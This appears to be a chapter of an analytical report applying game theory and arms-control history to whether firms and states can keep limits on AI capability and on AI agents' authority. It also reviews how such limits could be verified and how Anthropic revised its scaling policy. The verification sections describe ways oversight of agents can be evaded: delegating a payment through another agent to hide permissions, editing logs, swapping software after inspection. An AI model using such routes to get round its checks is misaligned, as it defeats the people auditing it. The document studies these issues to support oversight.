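Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about trust using a dynamic model. Two firms advance a dangerous technology, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

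### What repetition adds

Payment firms compete year after year, so a firm that defects can expect the other to respond. Suppose each firm restrains until the other defects, then defects permanently. This analysis leaves out the shared loss. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of earning 1 next year. It is below 1 because firms prefer money sooner and the business may not last.

Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). A firm that defects earns 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, which means

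*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and defection only 14. A firm that restrains against a rival who always defects gets nothing in the first year and 1 a year after that, which is worth 9. If both always defect, each gets 10. For the choice between the two plans, A's payoffs are:

| | B restrains until A defects | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains until B defects | 30 | 9 |
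| A always defects | 14 | 10 |

Each single year is a prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues likewise note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. A should restrain in the first year even if it thinks there is only a 6% chance that B will do the same, because it risks losing 1 for the chance of gaining 16.

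The calculation assumes that B notices the defection within a year and that neither firm knows when the competition will end. If both knew that the tenth year was the last, neither would restrain itself that year, because no punishment could follow. Their conduct in the ninth year would then have no effect on the tenth, so neither would restrain itself in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a game that companies play only once.

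### Why a decisive prize weakens punishment

Now suppose that a defection wins outright with probability *q*, and that the prize is worth 50. A firm that earned the lone defector's 5 every year for ever would have exactly that much, since 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. So the prize does not require fabulous profits, only a rival that can never answer. Defection is then worth

14(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 14 + 36*q*.

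Restraint is still worth 30, so it fails once *q* exceeds 16/36, or about 0.44.

Punishment deters a firm from defecting by cutting its later income from 3 a year to 1. But nobody can punish a firm that has won outright, so the threat matters only if the defection fails. Harsher punishment therefore helps little. Even if B could hold a failed defector to 0 in every year after the first, restraint would still fail if *q* exceeded 0.56.

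Patience also helps less than usual. In the ordinary repeated game, firms that care enough about the future will restrain themselves. With a decisive prize, patient firms give more weight to the future winnings as well as to the future punishment. If the prize is 5 a year for ever, restraint fails once *q* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*δ*), and this threshold stays below 0.5 however patient the firms are. A larger prize lowers the threshold quickly. At a discount factor of 0.9, a prize worth 200 makes restraint fail once *q* is above about 0.09.

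Even when *q* is too low to rule out restraint, the prize means a firm must be more confident that its rival will restrain. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and neither firm takes the whole market if both defect. Defecting against a firm that restrains is then worth 24.8. Restraining against a defector is worth only 6.3, because the defector takes the whole market 30% of the time. A firm must now be about 42% sure that its rival will restrain before it does so itself, compared with 6% without the prize.

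An expected shared loss has the opposite effect. At *q* = 0.6, defection is worth 35.6, so restraint becomes the better choice again if the defector's expected loss is more than 5.6. For most firms *q* is probably small, because the commercial evidence shows no decisive advantage from delegation.

### More than two actors

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups have more trouble than small ones providing what all their members want, because each member gets only a small share of the benefit of its own contribution. Suppose a firm gains 2 by delegating and causes expected losses of 6, spread evenly over the industry. If there are two firms, a firm that delegates bears 3 of the loss itself, so it chooses not to. If there are twenty, it bears only 0.3, so it delegates. When all twenty delegate, each gains 2 but bears losses of 6, which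 leaves it 4 worse off than if none had.

Olson also observed that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones. A firm with half the industry's business might bear half of every loss, and would then limit AI authority out of self-interest even if its small rivals did not.

Thomas Schelling's essay *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets. Playing without a helmet gave a player a slight edge and kept him from looking timid, but if everyone wore one, nobody would be at a disadvantage. Players could therefore want a rule that made helmets compulsory and still refuse to wear one without it. Similarly, a manager who asks for regulation while handing more authority to AI may sincerely want the regulation.

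Schelling also considered how many people must hold back for it to be worth their while even if everyone else delegates. In the industry of twenty, the answer is seven. Each of the seven loses 3.9 because of the other thirteen, slightly less than the 4 each would lose if all twenty delegated. The thirteen lose only 1.9 each. But if one of the seven left, the remaining six would each lose 4.2 and do better to delegate too, so every member has a small reason to stay. In a coalition of twelve, a member could leave and hope that the other eleven would still hold back.

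#### Automation and lost demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the logic of shared losses to firms that replace workers with AI. Replacing workers is closer to delegating authority to AI than racing to build it is, though a firm can automate the preparation of payments and still keep a person to approve them. In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the sector shares the loss in demand.

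Suppose a worker costs 100 and the AI system that replaces her costs 60, so the firm saves 40. She recovers a quarter of her lost pay elsewhere, and she used to spend 80% of her pay on the sector's goods, so the sector loses 0.8 × 75 = 60 in sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep her. With two firms, each bears only 30 of the loss from a job it automates, which is less than the 40 it saves. Both therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off per job than if neither had. Because automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, talks between them would not change the outcome.

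More competitors make the problem worse in this model because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Better AI also makes it worse. If AI also raises output, every firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but no firm's share grows when they all expand equally. An agreement among some of the firms only partly helps, because its members ignore the losses they cause to firms outside it.

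Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that the threat of retaliation could enforce an agreement, partly because automation is hard to reverse and punishment therefore cannot undo a defection. That objection seems too strong, because punishment only has to make defection unprofitable. In the example with two firms, a defector gains 10 in the first year and loses 20 in every year after its rival follows, so restraint holds if the discount factor is at least one third. With twenty firms, the defector gains 37 at first, and the discount factor must be at least 0.65. Their other reasons are better. Rivals cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated, and the difficulty grows with the number of firms.

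The result also depends on displaced workers' lost spending not being recovered. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would raise demand for everyone and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for their mechanism to be visible in profits.

#### Several developers in one race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

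Wioletta Dziuda gives the reason in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A payment firm is in this situation when its rival has already defected and *d*₂ is hardly larger than *d*₁.

According to the same account, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. In an illustrative calculation, the dangerous period lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule.

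The disagreement is about how a rival's restraint changes the gain from defecting. In the first payoff table, which has no shared loss, B gains 2 by defecting if A restrains and only 1 if A defects, so A's commitment to restraint gives B more reason to defect. In an assurance game, the same commitment would give B reason to restrain too. A company that limits its agents in the hope of setting an example needs to know which game it is in.

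Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. Because no laboratory can then get ahead, all of them slow to the pace they would have agreed on, even though the disaster they risk is the same as before.

### Two models of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, cutting safety improves a team's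 score only a little compared with the differences in capability between teams.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

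Knowing each other's capability can make teams more likely to cause a disaster. For two fully hostile teams at *μ* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees its rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

At full enmity, a team in this model regards a rival's safe victory as exactly as bad as a disaster, so a team that is going to lose has nothing to fear from taking risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption and gets a different result. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pausing state takes full precautions and moves more slowly, but it may still get there first.

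Four variables determine the outcome. The capability gap is one state's lead over the other. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win and can exceed 1. Technological uncertainty makes the winner less predictable and reduces what a state gains by racing.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a win by a racing state leads to catastrophe 15% of the time. If two equal states both pause, with *W* = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pause if *C* is above about 1.6.

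Against a rival that races, *C* has to be above 8.9. The difference is so large because the racing rival will probably win, so a lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%. In the terms of the payment example, *d*₁ is 0.123*C* and *d*₂ is 0.15*C*, so the second racer adds little to the danger from the first.

Their formulas give these thresholds for equal states under other assumptions:

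| Assumptions | Pause answers a pause if *C* exceeds | Pause answers a race if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, uncertainty 0.1, risk 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* lowered to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Risk lowered to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The two states' best replies combine into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's advantage more than the catastrophe. In Trust, the assurance game, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses and its rival races. For example, suppose *C* is 2 and one state has a lead of 0.2, enough to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. The leader then does best to pause, and its rival to race, whatever the other does. With the same *C* and no lead, they would be in Trust.

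The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. Under the model, a state that regards losing control as ten times as bad as winning is good should pause even if its rival races, and ten seems a low figure for human extinction. Yet neither the United States nor China has paused. Their governments may think the risk is much smaller than 15%, or they may not weigh the outcomes this way at all. Roussel and colleagues mention that elections can give leaders short-term reasons to act against a country's long-term interest.

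Armstrong and colleagues' most pessimistic results depend on treating disaster as no worse than defeat, which corresponds to *C* = 0 and *W* = 1 in the newer model. When disaster can be worse than defeat, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even between enemies, but only if each trusts the other or fears disaster very much.

### From building AI to delegating to it

The two tests for restraint apply to limits on authority as well as to limits on capability, but the stakes differ. The builders in these models compete for a prize that may be decisive, and they risk a catastrophe that would reach them all. A firm that drops human approval usually competes for a temporary gain, and its accidents will mostly be smaller and affect fewer people. The smaller prize makes restraint easier, but the smaller shared loss removes much of the fear that sustains the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.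 Many ordinary limits on delegation are therefore probably prisoner's dilemmas in any single year, and their survival without a law depends on firms expecting to compete again.

Repeated interaction should sustain restraint in delegating authority to AI better than restraint in building it. The models by Armstrong and by Roussel end when somebody wins, so there is no later round in which to punish a defector. Competition between payment firms has no set end, and a firm can punish a rival that drops its approval rule by dropping its own within days.

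Dividing a market among more firms weakens each firm's reason to protect the network they all depend on, because rivals share the losses from any damage to it. This holds whether the danger comes from building a model or from giving it bank credentials. Adding firms does not weaken a firm's reason to prevent mistakes when it bears the full loss itself.

Fudenberg and Koh's model applies less well to delegated authority, because the danger in it comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops. The firms can then keep earning safely from what they have built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the risk of going further outweighs the added profit. But an agent with access to a bank account is a danger for as long as it has that access. Two firms that agreed to delegate nothing further would still face the risk from the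 authority they had already delegated until they took it back.

Armstrong and colleagues warn about rivals knowing each other's capabilities, but two firms that rent the same model largely know this already. The warning is therefore not a reason to stop them from checking each other's permissions. Renting the same model also makes the firms equals, so neither has the lead that lets the front-runner in Subversion pause safely.

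Some military uses are closer to the models of building, because a force that expects its first strike to be decisive may not expect a second round.

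## Can a defection be detected in time to answer it?

Punishment can deter a firm from dropping its approval rule only if its rivals find out while they can still respond. Suppose payment firm A secretly lets its agents send money without approval. Firm B takes *D* months to discover this and another *ℓ* months to respond, and after *T* months A's lead is too large for a response to matter. B can answer in time only if

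*D* + *ℓ* < *T*.

The response window, *T* − *D*, is the time left after discovery. Better inspection lengthens it by shortening *D*, while *T* depends on how quickly A turns its extra authority into a lead.

### What an inspector would have to see

To know whether A still keeps its limit, an inspector must find out which accounts the agent can use, what approval rule is in force, whether a person approved each payment, and whether the agent can reach the bank without going through the approval step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists similar evidence for auditors, including the versions of the policy and the model, the scope of the agent's credentials, and any overrides. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also calls for a record of how authority passed from one agent to another before each action. Without that record, an agent that isn't allowed to pay could pass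 the job to one that is, and the first agent's permissions would look harmless.

A company's published description of its model is not enough to detect a defection. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an operator who says that the deployed agent is the documented one must show that identifiers recorded during each run match the approval gate in force. The paper also finds that the minimum audit fields in a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that someone approved a payment but not who received it.

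Even a complete log may not show whether anyone is checking the agent's work. Suppose A's employee rejects 10 of every 1,000 payments. She may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, or one error in ten from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time. An inspector could find out which by adding 20 faulty payments to her queue, since a careful reviewer would reject all of them and a careless one about two. Time stamps in the log also help. If she approved 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, she spent about 14 seconds on each.

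Missiles are easier to check than AI systems because inspectors can count and measure them. The INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, banned only one of two missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable measurement of an AI system would reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

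AI chips are physical objects too, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes to monitor them with functions built into the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that record power use. These could help expose a hidden data centre. They would be less useful for checking how much authority an AI has, because an AI agent that makes payments uses about the same power whether or not an employee must approve them.

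*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections of it. Ships have many uses, but warships are easy to recognise. Drones and cyber weapons rely on widespread technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and states have reached almost no agreements on technologies of this kind. The permissions of AI agents probably belong in the same group. Nobody can see from outside whether an agent needs approval, and to find out, an inspector would have to look through systems that the company uses for everything else.

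Even agreements on physical weapons often lack checks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% provide for no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### Logs, evaluators and informants

An audit compares the approvals a company has logged with what its agents did, so it is of little use if the company or the agent can edit the log. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on could overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

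A tamper-evident log makes such editing visible. In a common design, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. A company could still rewrite the whole log and recompute every code, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires another party to keep a checkpoint that an auditor can compare with the log.

A sealed log may still be incomplete, so the same paper calls for a second record that the agent does not write. For payments, the bank keeps that record. If the bank sent 10,000 payments and the log holds 8,000 approvals, 2,000 payments went out unapproved. An agent that changes software or directs research inside the company may leave no such outside record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise notes that systems a developer keeps secret and uses only internally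 are harder to monitor than those it has released.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This could help an inspector see whether the agent had effectively made the decision before a person approved it. Where several agents work together, the document makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records consistent, but that operator may be the company under suspicion.

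Unlike log auditors, evaluators who work on site can plant faulty payments, compare the permissions in force with the documented ones, and ask employees what happens when the queue gets long. However, they see only the systems the company shows them, and if they are only visiting, the company can change a permission after they leave. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that nobody call a result "verified" without saying who checked it, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the actor, and when they stopped checking.

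Whistleblowers need no new technology, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers personnel-based methods the most readily available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and interviews with staff in neutral locations. These methods work best when many people must know about a violation. One administrator can give an AI permission to approve payments, but the employees who used to approve them will notice that nobody asks them any more. Staff may see nothing worth reporting when a limit erodes gradually.

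Incident reports come in only after something has gone wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an anonymous reporting system as highly feasible within a year. But a firm whose unsupervised agents work well will have nothing to report while it takes its rivals' customers. Even if an accident occurs, outsiders may mistake the defection for a failed safeguard.

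### Weapons that look the same either way

The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a weapon that finds targets for an operator into one that attacks them on its own could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that an army could let inspectors read its software and upload a different version after they left. He considers it practically impossible to prove in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously.

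They propose checking after each attack whether a person ordered it. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. A cryptographic hash function then turns each record into a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit of the record. The station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact. The station's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's.

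The army keeps the records, and an international organisation collects only the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the records of selected attacks and checks that they produce the same codes. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

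This would make a record hard to falsify afterwards, but the record could not prove that the operator exercised judgement. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A video can show what was on the screen but not whether anyone thought about it. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation into the missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The likely cause was that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system had used old data classifying the school as a military compound, and people deferred to the system. A sealed record of such an attack could still contain a genuine human order.

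An army could also keep unregistered weapons outside the scheme, so rivals would need evidence that does not depend on its cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions faster than a human could manage, more drones than operators could control, and clues in wreckage. A drone that cannot receive remote commands was probably autonomous, and one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But drones that follow programmed routes can resemble an autonomous swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

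Some checks could slow the switch to autonomous weapons. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes examining which parts of a weapon its AI chips control, and using software hashes and other protections against tampering after an inspection. If the chip had no connection to the firing circuit, an army would have to rewire its weapons to make them autonomous, which takes longer than uploading new software and leaves more evidence.

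Gubrud and Altmann also expect powerful autonomous weapons to need large-scale testing that would be difficult to hide. This is a good argument about peacetime development of a new kind of swarm, but it is weaker for an army at war, which can test its software in combat. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons probably offered much less advantage than a force that reacts faster than its opponent.

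### When inspection reveals too much

A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of one state that could arm and another that wants to monitor it. The monitoring state rewards restraint with concessions and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* to the arming state and everyone can see it. If the effort fails, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. Restraint is the better choice if

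*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*,

where *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Take the invented values *δ* = 0.9, *S* = 5, *G* = 20 and *k* = 1. If *λ* is 0.2, the monitoring state must detect at least 47% of failed efforts to deter cheating. If *λ* is 0.3, it must detect 97%. Monitoring therefore has to be closer when a defection is likely to succeed quickly.

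But inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war. An agreement therefore also requires that inspections not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep its side of the deal. If deterring cheating takes more access than that, the two states cannot agree.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this security cost, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. The agreement would leave that state no more exposed and would save both states the cost of arming.

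Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Full access would have included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons.

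Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the ships' construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The INF Treaty succeeded after negotiators found a form of inspection that revealed less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

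These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but three chosen periods cannot establish how much of that arming was caused by fear of exposure. These cases do show that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating.

Limits on AI authority are likely to have the same problem. A full list of an agent's credentials would help anyone trying to break into the company, and the agent's logs contain customers' data. An army that opened its approval records would show an enemy how long its officers take to decide. Altmann's hash codes reduce the exposure because they reveal nothing until somebody asks for the originals. Firms could let a third party inspect their permissions and report only whether the firms had kept the limit. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor for states too, but it works only if both sides trust it.

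### How long can an agreement last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development, which is a limit on capability. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop research on more capable systems for 36 months, but either could secretly resume.

At the start, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more computing power to close it, and by month 24 it would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

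Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 from an open race, which is also what it gets if the other country catches it in time. If *P* is the chance of getting caught in time, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ *P* × 1 + (1 − *P*) × 3.2,

so *P* must be at least 32%. With an average of *m* findings a month and *w* months in which to act, *P* is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. Gan measures *w* from the start of the secret advance, so it equals the catch-up time if the other country can respond at once.

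Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If *w* is shorter, effective monitoring costs more than a country gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1)? |
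|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation is supportable until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would be supportable until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not agree even at the start. At the original monitoring cost, a two-month delay in responding would make cooperation supportable only until month 10.9.

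Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to pay off, and that overtaking the paused leader is enough to be decisive. The last assumption is doubtful, because in the same calibration the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after restarting on schedule. Even when cooperation can be sustained, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

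Rivals that are more alike have less time to detect and answer a defection. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, would need cheaper monitoring or other terms that keep cooperation worthwhile for longer.

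Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the security risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman describe. Including that risk could make an agreement impossible. In the main example, the two countries would never agree if it raised the cost per unit of monitoring from 27 to above 47, an increase of about three quarters.

### From a changed permission to a lead

The follower Gan describes needs months of research before it benefits from cheating. A company can change its agents' permissions in minutes, so its rivals may get no warning. But they can still respond until the defector's lead is too large to close, which may take much longer than changing the permissions.

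Firms usually have time to respond to a defection because the defector's lead grows slowly. In the earlier example, the defector grows 5% a month while its rival grows 3%. If a 50% lead would be decisive, the defector would need 21 months to reach it. Even if the rival discovered the change only at a six-monthly audit and took another month to respond, it would have 14 months left.

This window can shrink even while both firms keep the limit, because the same change of permission brings a larger gain as models improve, much as computing power accumulates during Gan's pause. If a defector could grow 10% a month instead of 5%, it would reach its 50% lead in about six months, while the audit and response could take seven. Firms would then need more frequent audits or continuous monitoring to maintain the same limit.

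When a single military strike could be decisive, the time available to respond depends on how fast an army can change its AI systems' permissions. *T* may then be minutes, and none of the methods above would reliably detect the change in time for a response. Altmann's records become available months later, so they may help to punish a government that expects to be held to account, but they come too late to save the country it attacked. Rivals have a better chance of detecting the preparations, such as tests and exercises without human control. They can also lengthen *T* by ensuring that their own forces survive a first strike, as the nuclear powers did when they built forces that could retaliate after an attack.

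A war of attrition leaves more time to respond. If autonomous drones help one side gain ground over several months, the other can examine the ones it shoots down and change its own weapons. The time it has to do this depends on how quickly its opponent's lead grows. Kallenborn's forensic methods could be fast enough, at least against drones that do not destroy themselves.

The time available to detect and answer a state's defection depends on that state's quickest route to a decisive lead. Delegating more to AI in tax offices and state-owned companies would probably take years to change the balance of power, so this route leaves a long window. AI research could be faster, because a state that let agents run experiments without approval would be using the extra authority to build more capable systems. The window could then be months, as in Gan's model. If a state can launch a disarming strike,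 the window is only as long as it takes to change an AI system's permissions, and inspecting the state's civilian agents would not lengthen it.

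## What have AI companies done with their own limits under competition?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous their capabilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. No company had published such a framework before, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

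This policy mainly limited capability, because it governed what Anthropic would train and release. It had much less to do with the authority a model received afterwards. A payment firm could have connected a released model to its bank account and dismissed the employee who approved payments, and Anthropic would still have kept its pledge. The policy is still useful evidence of what a company did with a burdensome promise once it expected its rivals not to match it.

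### The pause commitment and its replacement

The pledge had an exception from the start, but the 2023 version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in place well before Anthropic dropped the pledge, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

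Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

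Anthropic therefore withdrew before any rival had forced it to choose. A firm could do this in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so the episode does not show which one the developers are in.

Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could be obliged to stop work if it found that a model had reached a dangerous level, which gave the company a reason to avoid that finding. Approval rules that loosen as agents prove reliable have the same weakness if the developer judges their reliability.

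### What still binds Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also let staff report violations anonymously, and it will pay for an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

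Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

An appendix about competitors still contains a commitment to delay. The commitment applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

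| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until it matches their safeguards |
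| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

None of this requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut safeguards is strongest.

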